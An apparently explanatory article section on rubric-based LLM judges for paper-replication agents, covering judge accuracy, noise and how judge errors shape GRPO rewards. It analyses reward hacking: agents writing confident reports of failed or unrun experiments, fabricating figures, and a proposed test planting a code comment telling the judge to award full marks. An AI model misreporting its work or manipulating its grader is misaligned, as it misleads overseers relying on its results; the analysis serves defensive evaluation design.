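Testing draft criteria on real attempts may help more than extra computation. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts several rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a set of sample answers. It then adds criteria for requirements or flaws that the draft missed, and removes shallow or irrelevant ones. Across five benchmarks of professional, clinical, consumer and general tasks, scores from its rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing generator did.

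This approach suits GRPO, because a criterion that every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, doesn't distinguish between them. Replica's training already produces eight rollouts per task, which could serve as the samples. But a builder would have to be careful about removing criteria that every attempt fails, because on a hard paper these could easily include matching the main result.

### Replica's five dimensions

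In Replica, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task, working from a short general prompt by Falck and colleagues. The rubric has five dimensions:

- visual fidelity: how closely the new figure resembles the original
- claim reproduction: how well the results support the paper's scientific claim
- implementation fidelity: whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- experimental effort: whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
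- scientific integrity: whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat.

The judge gives each dimension a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the average of the five. The rubric describes attempts that would deserve 0, 0.5 and 1 for the first three dimensions, but only 0 and 1 for effort. The sample rubrics that Falck and colleagues publish do not spell out the integrity dimension for each task.

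One sample covers another figure from the 2002 paper on precise timing. The paper compares a standard recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, with a version that has extra "peephole" connections. It claims that the peephole version needs less training, particularly for measuring longer intervals. An agent gets 0 for implementation if it trains only one of the networks, and 0.5 if it builds both but leaves out one of the three sets of peephole connections. For full marks, it must build both correctly and test them on several intervals, though it may use fewer repetitions than the original experiment.

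Falck and colleagues hide the original figure from Claude while it writes the rubric, so that the criteria reflect the paper's claims and don't reward an agent for copying axis ranges, formatting or exact values. Claude therefore has to guess what the figure contains. In the peephole rubric, it inferred from other parts of the paper that the figure would have a separate curve for each network, and it made a single-curve plot worth only 0.5 for visual fidelity. If the guess were wrong, a faithful copy could lose marks. The judge does see the original figure, so it might notice such a mistake.

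As in PaperBench, an agent can get a fairly high score without reproducing the claim. It would score 70% with full marks for implementation, effort and integrity, half marks for visual fidelity and none for the claim. Integrity counts for only a fifth of the score, so an agent that cheated and lost marks nowhere else could score 80%. In practice, a fabricated figure should lose more than that fifth, since the peephole rubric also gives it 0 for the claim, but only if the judge catches the fabrication.

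### Many leaves or a few dimensions

*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, gives several reasons to score criteria separately. Separate scoring reduces halo effects, in which one impressive feature raises the marks for everything else. It also lets people measure how reliably a judge applies each criterion, and it shows developers where a system fails. PaperBench's leaves and Replica's dimensions both provide this last benefit. For example, Falck and colleagues could see that their trained agent's lead over Claude came mostly from effort and claim reproduction, while the two were about level on integrity. But a single Replica judge scores all five dimensions in the same session, so an attractive figure could still influence its assessment of the experiment.

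RAND, an American research organisation, found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, however, that splitting a grading task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. It recommends using a single rubric by default, but says a list of items may help when the grading model is small or the criteria are long and itemised. PaperBench arguably fits both exceptions, since its standard judge was o3-mini and its rubrics have hundreds of items. The case for so many items is weaker with a stronger judge.

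Pass-or-fail leaves also give no credit when an agent completes most of a criterion. The Execution leaf quoted earlier covers every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning method in one of the paper's tables, so an agent that ran all but one should fail it. A graded dimension can give partial credit. This is particularly useful in Replica, where most agents have to scale down the experiment and grading has to measure how much of it they preserved.

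Graded dimensions also make it easier to credit different ways of doing the same work. Replica's rubric for a paper on boosting, a method that combines many simple predictors, accepts a library version, the agent's own code, or a closely related algorithm. The PaperBench leaf about 32 bins allows no alternatives. That is reasonable if the number of bins affects the result, but otherwise an agent that uses a different number loses credit for a harmless difference.

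This flexibility makes a graded score less informative about what the agent did. A person can check whether an agent used 32 bins, but can't easily check whether its implementation deserved 0.6 or 0.7, especially when the rubric describes only 0, 0.5 and 1. I think leaves are worth the extra work for a public benchmark, because readers can see exactly which results an agent matched. For training on hundreds of tasks, a few graded dimensions are more practical, as long as the judge ranks rollouts consistently.

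### Keeping the rubric from the agent

PaperBench and Replica both hide the rubric from the agent. Starace and colleagues wanted to stop agents from fitting their work to the grading criteria and make them work out from the paper what needed replicating. A PaperBench rubric would also give the agent very helpful instructions, since it lists the necessary steps in rough order and one of the paper's authors has checked it. In Replica, the rubric would tell the agent what the missing figure should show.

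Falck and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent during training so that it learns to produce good replications in general, without tailoring its work to particular criteria. They still give the broad standard in the task instructions: the code should follow the paper's method, the overall trend matters more than exact data points, and the write-up affects the grade.

Scores and feedback reveal some of what the judge rewards, even when the rubric's text is hidden. The instructions that Claude rewrote for Codex listed the figure's format, the trend, the mechanism, effort and integrity as the things that counted, and these are essentially Replica's five dimensions. Those instructions hardly helped, so knowing the dimensions alone seems to be of little use. The descriptions of what earns 0, 0.5 or 1 on a particular task would be much more useful to an agent trying to game the grade.

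## Grading with a language-model judge and checking the judge

The judge has to apply the finished rubric to a folder of unfamiliar code. PaperBench's judge reads files and grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. Replica's judge is a coding agent that can search the whole workspace and run the code it finds. PaperBench and Replica both compared their judges with human experts, with rather different results.

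### How PaperBench's judge works

Starace and colleagues call their judge SimpleJudge. It wraps a fixed procedure around an ordinary language model, usually o3-mini, and repeats the procedure for every leaf:

1. A program collects the files that the judge may see for that type of leaf. Of the experiments' outputs, it keeps only text-based data files.
2. If the files fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the model gets all of them. If they don't, the model sees a list of file names, ranks them by relevance to the leaf, and gets the top ten, or as many of those as fit.
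3. The model also receives the paper, the authors' clarifications and the neighbouring criteria. It describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the submission with that description, and gives a 0 or a 1 with reasons.
4. GPT-4o extracts the verdict from the written answer.

The judge explains every verdict, and a person can check the explanation. But the judge can't run anything, and on a large submission it chooses which files to read by their names alone. Starace and colleagues also instruct it to fail anything that appears to be missing, so a correct function could fail because its file is badly named. The judge never sees results that exist only as images. The *Autorubric* framework offers a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases, but SimpleJudge must always choose pass or fail.

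Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (short pieces of text), which cost $66 with o3-mini at March 2025 prices. Grading only the Code Development leaves costs about $10. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would take 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. That looks low, since they also say grading can take tens of hours.

In a benchmark, the $66 cost of grading an attempt is small compared with the $400 cost of the attempt itself. In training, grading all of Faraday's attempts at that price would cost about $3.5 million. Starace and colleagues tried to save money by cutting off the rubric tree at a chosen depth and having the judge give each remaining branch a score between 0 and 1. On one submission, cutting at depth three reduced the grading cost to a tenth and barely changed the score, but they also saw cases where the method worked badly.

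### Replica's coding agent as judge

Replica's judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Falck and colleagues give it the same computing power the agent had and ten minutes to explore the finished workspace.

If a curve in the new figure looks suspiciously smooth, the judge can find the script that drew it, see which file the data came from, look in the log for the run that wrote the file, and rerun a small part of the experiment. SimpleJudge could do some of this by reading, but only if it were given the right files.

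The judge decides where to look, so two gradings of the same rollout can rest on different evidence. Falck and colleagues reduced the resulting variation late in training by averaging three gradings of each rollout. The judge also reads the agent's own write-up and, with only ten minutes, may rely on it too much.

### JudgeEval: comparing verdicts leaf by leaf

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a test for judges, to find out whether SimpleJudge could replace an expert grader. They took partial replications of five papers, graded the rubric leaves by hand and treated those grades as the right answers. Then they ran SimpleJudge with several models.

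Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of leaves deserving a pass that the judge passed. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low.

| Model used in SimpleJudge | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
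| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | none |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, since o1 was barely better at more than twelve times the price.

Two judges with the same F1 can give very different replication scores. Suppose experts pass 60 of 100 equally weighted leaves. One judge also passes 60, but only 50 of them are leaves the experts passed. Its precision and recall are both 50/60, so its F1 is 0.83. It grades 20 leaves incorrectly, but its 10 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails cancel out, so it gives the correct score of 60%. A more lenient judge passes all 60 leaves the experts passed and 24 others. Its F1 is also 0.83, but it gives a score of 84%.

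o3-mini's precision and recall were both 0.83, so its errors seem to have been fairly balanced on average. That is good for a benchmark score, though the balance could easily differ from one paper to the next.

SimpleJudge was weakest on Code Development leaves, where it has to decide whether code is correct by reading it. Agents in the 2025 tests earned most of their credit on these leaves, so the overall F1 probably overstates how well the judge graded that work. It certainly overstates the quality of grading in PaperBench Code-Dev, which has no other leaves. The score of 0.94 for Result Match shows that the judge can compare outputs with a paper, but not that it would notice faked outputs, since it grades these leaves without the source code.

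JudgeEval is also small, covering only five papers. A judge may repeat one misunderstanding across many leaves of a submission, so hundreds of leaves from five papers contain less information than the same number from fifty. Some submissions were edited versions of the authors' code, and an agent's code may fail differently, for example by leaving a function empty while the documentation describes it as finished. Starace and colleagues did not include submissions designed to fool the judge, and recommended that others test this. They also did not measure how often two experts would disagree, so nobody knows how close 0.83 is to the best score a judge could get.

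### What newer judges achieve

Judges have improved a lot since early 2025. *Idea2Plan* (2025) describes a similar test on research plans. Two people graded one AI-written plan for each of 30 papers, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937, but grading a plan is easier than grading a replication because a plan contains no experiment to check. Every judge in the test gave more false passes than false failures.

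RuVerBench comes closer to replication. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues collected 2,458 cases, each consisting of an AI system's output, one rubric criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and a log of a coding agent's work in the other 843. The logs average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence.

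Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the percentage of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on average.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

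The best model on each kind of output was about as accurate as the human annotators, and models released since June 2026 are probably better. This is encouraging for replication but doesn't prove that judges would do as well there. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check, about 6% of the source criteria, and a real rubric may still contain some. The material in PaperBench is also longer. SimpleJudge's 50 million tokens are roughly 120,000 per leaf of an average rubric, more than twice the length of a RuVerBench coding log.

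Judges commonly made two kinds of mistake: accepting partial evidence as complete, and adding a requirement that wasn't in the criterion, such as particular wording. In a simplified example of the first, an assistant had to keep a rule secret. It refused to reveal a password but mentioned the rule while refusing, and the judge passed it. A judge grading a replication would make the same mistake if it passed an Execution leaf that covers six models when the agent ran only four.

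Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. On the logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, Claude was the strict one. So a judge that is strict on one kind of work may not be strict on another.

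Peng and colleagues then tested some common ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the cases. Three of their findings bear directly on replication:

- Grading several criteria in one call saves money but hurts accuracy on long logs. With four or five criteria per call, every model did worse on coding logs, often by more than ten points.
- Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings helps, but nearly all the gain comes from the first three to five votes. Further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.
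- Instructions have unpredictable effects. Demanding explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

The result on grading several criteria together supports PaperBench's expensive practice of grading leaves separately and raises a mild concern about Replica, whose judge scores five dimensions in one session. The result is hard to reconcile with RAND's finding that splitting a rubric into separate criteria made grading worse. The length of the material may explain the difference, since a judge searching a long log for several things at once can easily miss one.

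### Does Replica's judge agree with experts?

Falck and colleagues write in their abstract that their judge "agrees with human assessment of replication quality". The main evidence is a study in which 19 experts, all with a PhD or working towards one, produced 76 rankings of rollouts.

Each expert ranked six rollouts of one task without knowing which agent had produced them. Four rollouts came from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Claude and one from Codex. The experts had the paper, the original figure, the agents' logs and their code. Falck and colleagues asked them to give the science more weight than the plot's appearance and to trust their own judgement.

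The researchers compared these rankings with those of two judges. The first was the judge described above, which used a rubric for each task. The second used the same GPT-5.5 agent but had a single fixed prompt based on the experts' instructions.

They chose the tasks to bring out differences between the judges. From 131 tasks that an expert could reasonably assess, they kept those on which both judges had given the six rollouts widely spread scores. They then took the tasks on which the judges disagreed most, until they had ten, each from a different paper. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which judge is closer to human opinion, because a task on which both judges agree can't distinguish them.

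Falck and colleagues measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of rollout pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six rollouts give 15 pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
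|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Plainer judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Plainer judge and experts | 0.15 | about 58% |

On these tasks, the rubric judge ranked two rollouts in the same order as an expert about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Falck and colleagues also looked at pairs that the two judges ranked in opposite orders, excluding those with score gaps too small to be meaningful. The experts agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of these pairs. This result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if experts had no real preference between the judges (p = 0.109).

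The choice of tasks explains some of the weak agreement. When two judges rank a pair in opposite orders, an expert can agree with only one of them, so a set full of such pairs lowers the judges' average agreement with experts. Good researchers may also disagree on these tasks, which would lower agreement between experts too. The judge probably matches experts more often on ordinary tasks. When the researchers looked at rollouts where it had put Faraday far ahead of its rivals, most experts agreed with it.

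Even so, the study doesn't justify the claim in the abstract. The rubric judge's advantage in τ was only 0.04, although picking tasks on which the judges disagree ought to magnify any advantage. The rubric judge also agreed with experts less than two experts agreed with each other, and a judge could exceed the experts' figure of 0.30. Each expert's ranking contains some personal quirks, so a judge that captured exactly what experts have in common should agree with a single expert more than another expert does.

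Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the experts disagreed on several of the tasks. They also point out that the rubric judge is more consistent than humans, but that comparison is a little unfair because it compares one model grading twice with two different people. Asking the same expert to rank the same rollouts again a month later would be a better test.

The results show that a separate rubric for each task makes the judge more consistent than a fixed prompt does, but they don't establish what the judge is consistently measuring. The judge may differ from the experts because the rubric gives a fifth of the credit for resembling the original figure, while the experts were told that formatting didn't matter. However, the fixed-prompt judge used the experts' own instructions and matched them no better. Repeating the study on randomly chosen tasks, and comparing the judge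 with the combined ranking of several experts, would give a much clearer answer.

### When the judge grades its own model

In Replica, GPT-5.5 is both the judge and the model in the Codex agent that competes with Faraday. It also wrote Faraday's code in the later stages of training and in the final tests. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubrics the judge used to grade Claude Opus 4.8. In PaperBench, too, one model, o3-mini, was both the judge and one of the agents.

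A judge might favour work by its own model, but the published scores show no obvious favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored Claude above OpenAI's Codex, and in PaperBench's main test o3-mini gave its own agent the lowest score of six. *Autorubric* reports a test of research assistants in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave Google's assistant a smaller lead over OpenAI's (3.9 points) than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (7.2 points).

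None of this rules out a milder bias toward GPT-5.5's code, and without one Claude might have beaten Codex by more. Such a bias would probably have little effect on the comparison between Faraday and Codex, because GPT-5.5 wrote the code for both, but it could favor Faraday over Claude.

Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favouritism, and they are harder to detect. If GPT-5.5 misreads an equation when writing Faraday's code, it may well misread it the same way when grading. Averaging three gradings by GPT-5.5 wouldn't help. RuVerBench suggests a different model might catch the mistake, because the errors of different models overlapped little.

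Regrading with another company's model is a cheap way to check for both problems. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, does this with Claude Opus 5.5. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.94, and switching judges changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points and left the ranking the same. In *Autorubric*'s comparison, the choice of judge did affect a result. Both judges put Google's assistant first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. The two judges agreed on individual criteria 78.5% of the time.

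### What to check before trusting a judge

Many builders don't compare their judge's grades with human grades. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which reviews how researchers evaluate methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, reports that these researchers rarely check their automated judges against human judgements. For a replication environment, the comparison should use a random sample of real rollouts from that environment, and at least two experts should grade each one so that the builder knows how much experts disagree.

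The builder should check the judge's grades in the form they will be used in. If a benchmark reports which results an agent matched, the judge has to be right about individual rubric leaves. If the grade is a reward for GRPO, the judge has to rank rollouts of the same paper correctly, and a high F1 on leaves doesn't guarantee that.

An evaluation of the judge should count false passes and false failures separately for each type of leaf. If only 5 of 100 Result Match leaves should pass, a judge that fails all 100 is 95% accurate but identifies none of the replicated results.

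Grading the same submissions several times reveals judge noise, the variation between gradings by the same judge. In a test described in *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini graded the same answers eight times against expert-written criteria, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of them. High agreement doesn't rule out judge bias, an error in one direction that the judge repeats every time.

Submissions of known quality can reveal a judge's bias. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, had judges grade expert reference answers as well as a model's answers. A judge that fails many expert answers is too strict, or its rubric is wrong. In replication, the best equivalent would be code that experts have already used to obtain the paper's results, such as the code behind PRBench. The authors' own repositories are less suitable because Starace and colleagues found that they are often incomplete or contain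 bugs.

Builders should also test the judge on deliberately bad submissions. They can make a single change to a good submission, so that they know the right verdict in advance. For example, they can replace an experiment with a script that prints the paper's numbers, swap in an easier dataset, drop one of the methods under comparison, or claim in the write-up that a failed run succeeded. The scores relevant to the change should fall, and the others should stay about the same. Another useful test is to add a code comment instructing the judge to award full marks.

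These checks go out of date. A new judge model can respond differently to the same prompt, as Peng and colleagues found, and a judge that works on one-hour experiments may be less reliable on longer ones. Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on experiments lasting up to eight hours without validating the judge at that scale. Training also changes the submissions, because the agent learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Experts therefore need to keep grading new rollouts during training, especially the highest-scoring ones.

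## How judge error changes the training reward

With an F1 of 0.83 on JudgeEval, SimpleJudge could give dozens of wrong verdicts on a typical PaperBench rubric. In training, the pattern of these errors matters more than their number, because GRPO compares rollouts of the same paper and errors that affect every rollout alike mostly cancel out. If the errors favour a particular behaviour, however, training reinforces that behaviour.

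### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

Suppose the judge passes a leaf that the submission meets with probability *a*, and a leaf that it doesn't meet with probability *b*. A perfect judge has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If the submission's true score is *s*, then leaves with a share *s* of the weight deserve to pass, and they earn credit at the rate *a*. The other leaves, with a share 1 − *s*, earn false credit at the rate *b*. The expected score is therefore

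*as* + *b*(1 − *s*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*s*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a true score of 0.2 becomes 0.34 and a true score of 0.5 becomes 0.55. Both judged scores are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. Very good work is scored too low, with a true score of 0.9 becoming 0.83.

False passes matter most when the agent is weak. If the true score is 0.2, the judge awards 0.34, and nearly half of that (0.16) is false credit. If the true score is 0.5, the false share is only 18%. An agent at the start of training, or working on a very hard paper, can earn much of its reward for things it hasn't done, even from a fairly accurate judge.

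### Why a longer rubric doesn't always help

The actual score varies around this expected value. If the judge's errors on different leaves are independent and the rubric has *n* equal leaves, the variance of the score is

[*s* × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × *b*(1 − *b*)] / *n*.

At a true score of 0.5, this variance is 0.125/*n*. The standard deviation is about 0.18 for four leaves and 0.035 for 100, because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other more as the number of leaves grows. Unequal weights undo much of this benefit. If one of the 100 leaves carries half the weight, the score is about as noisy as with four equal leaves.

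Errors that many leaves share don't offset each other. When a submission is too long for SimpleJudge to read in full, the judge picks files by name, and if it leaves out the file with the training code, it may fail every leaf that depends on that file. A misinterpretation of the paper's method can likewise cause errors across a whole branch of the rubric. If the errors on any two of 100 equal leaves have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the score's error is 0.16, instead of 0.035 with independent errors. Adding more leaves barely reduces it.

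Grading each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* recommends, doesn't help if the judge misreads a file the same way in every call.

### What GRPO does with the scores

GRPO turns each score into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the choices made in that rollout. The standard formula is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

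where *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*. Four rollouts with true scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.112, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Falck and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the other seven in its group. This multiplies every distance from the group average by 8/7 and leaves the order unchanged.

If the judge above grades these four rollouts, their expected scores are 0.34, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.55. The advantages are the same as before, because subtracting the mean removes any error that shifts all the scores by the same amount, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any error that shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. A lenient judge can therefore give inaccurate benchmark scores and still rank rollouts well. In one *Autorubric* test on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge's scores were 0.17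 too high on average but had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores.

Random errors don't cancel in this way. This judge would, on average, give two rollouts with true scores of 0.4 and 0.5 scores of 0.48 and 0.55. If its errors are independent, it scores the worse rollout higher about 8% of the time on a rubric with 100 equally weighted leaves and about 27% of the time on one with 20.

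Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If four equally good rollouts receive scores of 0.34, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.36, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. This meaningless two-point gap changes the agent about as much as the real thirty-point gap in the earlier example.

Purely random errors don't favour any particular behaviour, so their effects tend to average out over many groups. But they still waste expensive rollouts and make the reward more variable. Falck and colleagues identify a highly variable reward as one source of the instability that can make long training runs collapse.

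### How a persuasive submission wins

The cancellation works only if *a* and *b* are the same for every rollout in the group. Suppose that rollouts A, B and C report their work honestly, while D, the worst of the four, has a confident write-up about experiments that failed or never ran. The judge still passes 90% of the leaves that D meets, but the write-up raises its rate of false passes from 20% to 70%. In this invented example, the group looks like this:

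| Rollout | True score | Advantage it deserves | Judge's expected score | Advantage it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.41 | −1.10 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.34 | 0.74 | 1.59 |

Training now pushes the agent strongly towards D's behaviour. It hardly reinforces A, the best rollout, and it discourages B, even though B was better than average. Even a less persuasive write-up, with a false-pass rate of 46%, would have given D the same score as A.

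A misleading behaviour increases the reward whenever the false credit it gains exceeds the credit lost through worse work. With this judge, each point of true score adds *a* − *b* = 0.7 points of reward, so the 30-point difference in true score between D and A becomes a 21-point difference in reward. With a judge that passes 70% of met leaves and 40% of unmet ones, the difference in reward would be only 9 points. A less accurate judge therefore makes deception more rewarding, even if the judge is no easier to mislead.

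The problem also becomes harder to see as it spreads, because the average reward rises, which looks like progress. Once every rollout in a group has a write-up like D's, they all receive false credit, and most of it cancels when their rewards are compared. But real quality now counts at a rate of only 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and an agent that resumed reporting its failures would fall below the group average.

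Behaviour that exploits a judge's habits is harmless if the builder also wants that behaviour. For example, training against SimpleJudge would probably teach an agent to give its files clear names, which human readers would appreciate too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. This framework could eventually help builders quantify such effects in real training runs.

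### How much of Replica's reward is noise

Falck and colleagues measured judge noise as a share of the score differences within a group, which is the measure that matters for GRPO. They took 16 groups of eight rollouts from updates 430 to 461 of Faraday's training, and had the rubric judge and the plainer judge with a fixed prompt each score every rollout eight times. They then calculated how much of the variance within each group came from a judge giving the same rollout different scores, and how this share changed with the number of gradings they averaged.

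If *N* is the variance between repeated gradings of one rollout and *D* is the variance of the lasting differences between rollouts, averaging *m* gradings gives a noise share of

(*N*/*m*) / (*D* + *N*/*m*).

If *N* and *D* were equal, noise would account for 50% of the variance with one grading, 25% with three and 11% with eight.

The rubric judge was less noisy than the plainer one at every number of gradings, and three of its gradings were about as good as eight of the plainer judge's. By the formula, a single grading from the plainer judge contained about 2.7 times as much noise relative to the differences between rollouts. Each update has 80 rollouts, so reaching the same noise share takes 240 grading sessions with the rubric judge and would take 640 with the plainer one. Each session takes up to ten minutes. Faraday's training switched from one grading per rollout to three at update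 491.

The calculation counts every consistent score difference between rollouts as signal, so a low noise share doesn't mean the reward is correct. If a judge gave D a score of 0.74 every time, D's undeserved lead would lower the measured noise share.

Averaging has the same limitation, because the average of *m* gradings has a smaller variance than a single grading but the same expected value. If the rubric in the example has 20 equal leaves and the errors are independent, D wrongly scores higher than A about 94% of the time when each is graded once, and more than 99% of the time when each score is the average of three gradings.

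### What happened when a model trained against a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how judge error affects a whole training run. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which the model never saw. In each field, they did two training runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

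The researchers then regraded the answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. Every 25 steps, they calculated how much of the credit for criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass was rejected by all three panel models.

| | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
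| Weak judge, science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the model had newly learned to get credit for was missing. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together.

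A judge that is right 83% of the time can still give 39% of new credit wrongly because the untrained model's answers met only a minority of the criteria. When most criteria are unmet, false passes make up a large share of all passes, as in the calculation for a true score of 0.2. Agents that replicate papers often start from low scores too, so a judge's overall accuracy may similarly overstate how reliable their reward is.

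The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains. False credit rose about as much in the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the one with 7 billion.

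Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The judges accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the specific one. These three types were about equally common. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the mix hardly changed during training. The model seemed mainly to use existing kinds of loophole more often, rather than discover new ones.

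A judge could plausibly make all three mistakes when grading a replication. For example, it might infer from the documentation that an experiment ran. Replica's GPT-5.5 judge is far stronger than GPT-4o mini and can inspect the work directly, but it also has to check far more material than a written answer of at most 2,000 tokens. We therefore can't estimate its error rate from these results.

### Noticing when training has stopped helping

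A better judge removed most of the false credit in these experiments. Builders who can't afford a strong judge for every rollout could use one on a sample, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel, and stop training when the strong judge's scores no longer rise with the reward.

The researchers also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. At first, the answers are much less probable without the rubric, but the difference shrinks as training teaches the model to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. If the difference stops shrinking while the reward keeps rising, the extra reward probably comes from the judge's mistakes.

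This measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. With the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest point at the end, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

The check would take a lot of compute for paper replication. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions at every checkpoint, and a single Replica rollout can take an hour. The check would also need agents that already do much better when given the rubric. The medical model did, but an agent that can't get an experiment to work may not benefit much from a description of the expected result.

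### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric omits something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to errors or things to avoid. The model learned to write much longer answers that covered more of the listed points and also made more false claims.

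The comparison somewhat disadvantages the trained model, because judges working without the rubric were told to score conciseness and count factual errors, so long answers were likely to lose. Mahmoud and colleagues also call their explanation correlational, because they didn't retrain the model on rubrics with more weight on errors. Still, the drop in factual correctness matters for a medical assistant, and the rubric scores barely reflected it.

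PaperBench's rubrics would probably create a similar incentive if someone used them for training, because their leaves can only add credit. A false statement in the documentation or a lot of unnecessary code doesn't lower the score unless it causes a leaf to fail, whereas one more partly relevant experiment might raise it. Graders could add criteria that subtract credit, but listing what a good replication contains is much easier than listing all the ways one can be misleading.

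Replica's integrity and implementation dimensions offer some protection because they can lower the score for bad practice. However, none of its five dimensions covers code clarity, and one of the paper authors who reviewed Faraday's work complained about needlessly convoluted calculations. The coding agent may have caused this, but the rubric does little to reward Faraday for fixing it.

### Does judging the whole rollout leave less to exploit?

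Falck and colleagues are more optimistic about this kind of reward. They argue that an automatic test gives the agent a fixed target to manipulate because it must be specified in advance, while a judge that reviews a whole rollout afterward is a moving target. They suggest that training on open-ended tasks may therefore encourage less reward hacking, though they say it is not yet known whether this holds at larger scale.

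A judge that reads the code can penalize an agent for using a trick to match the paper's final number, even if nobody anticipated that trick when writing the rubric. A test that only compares the agent's number with the paper's would miss it.

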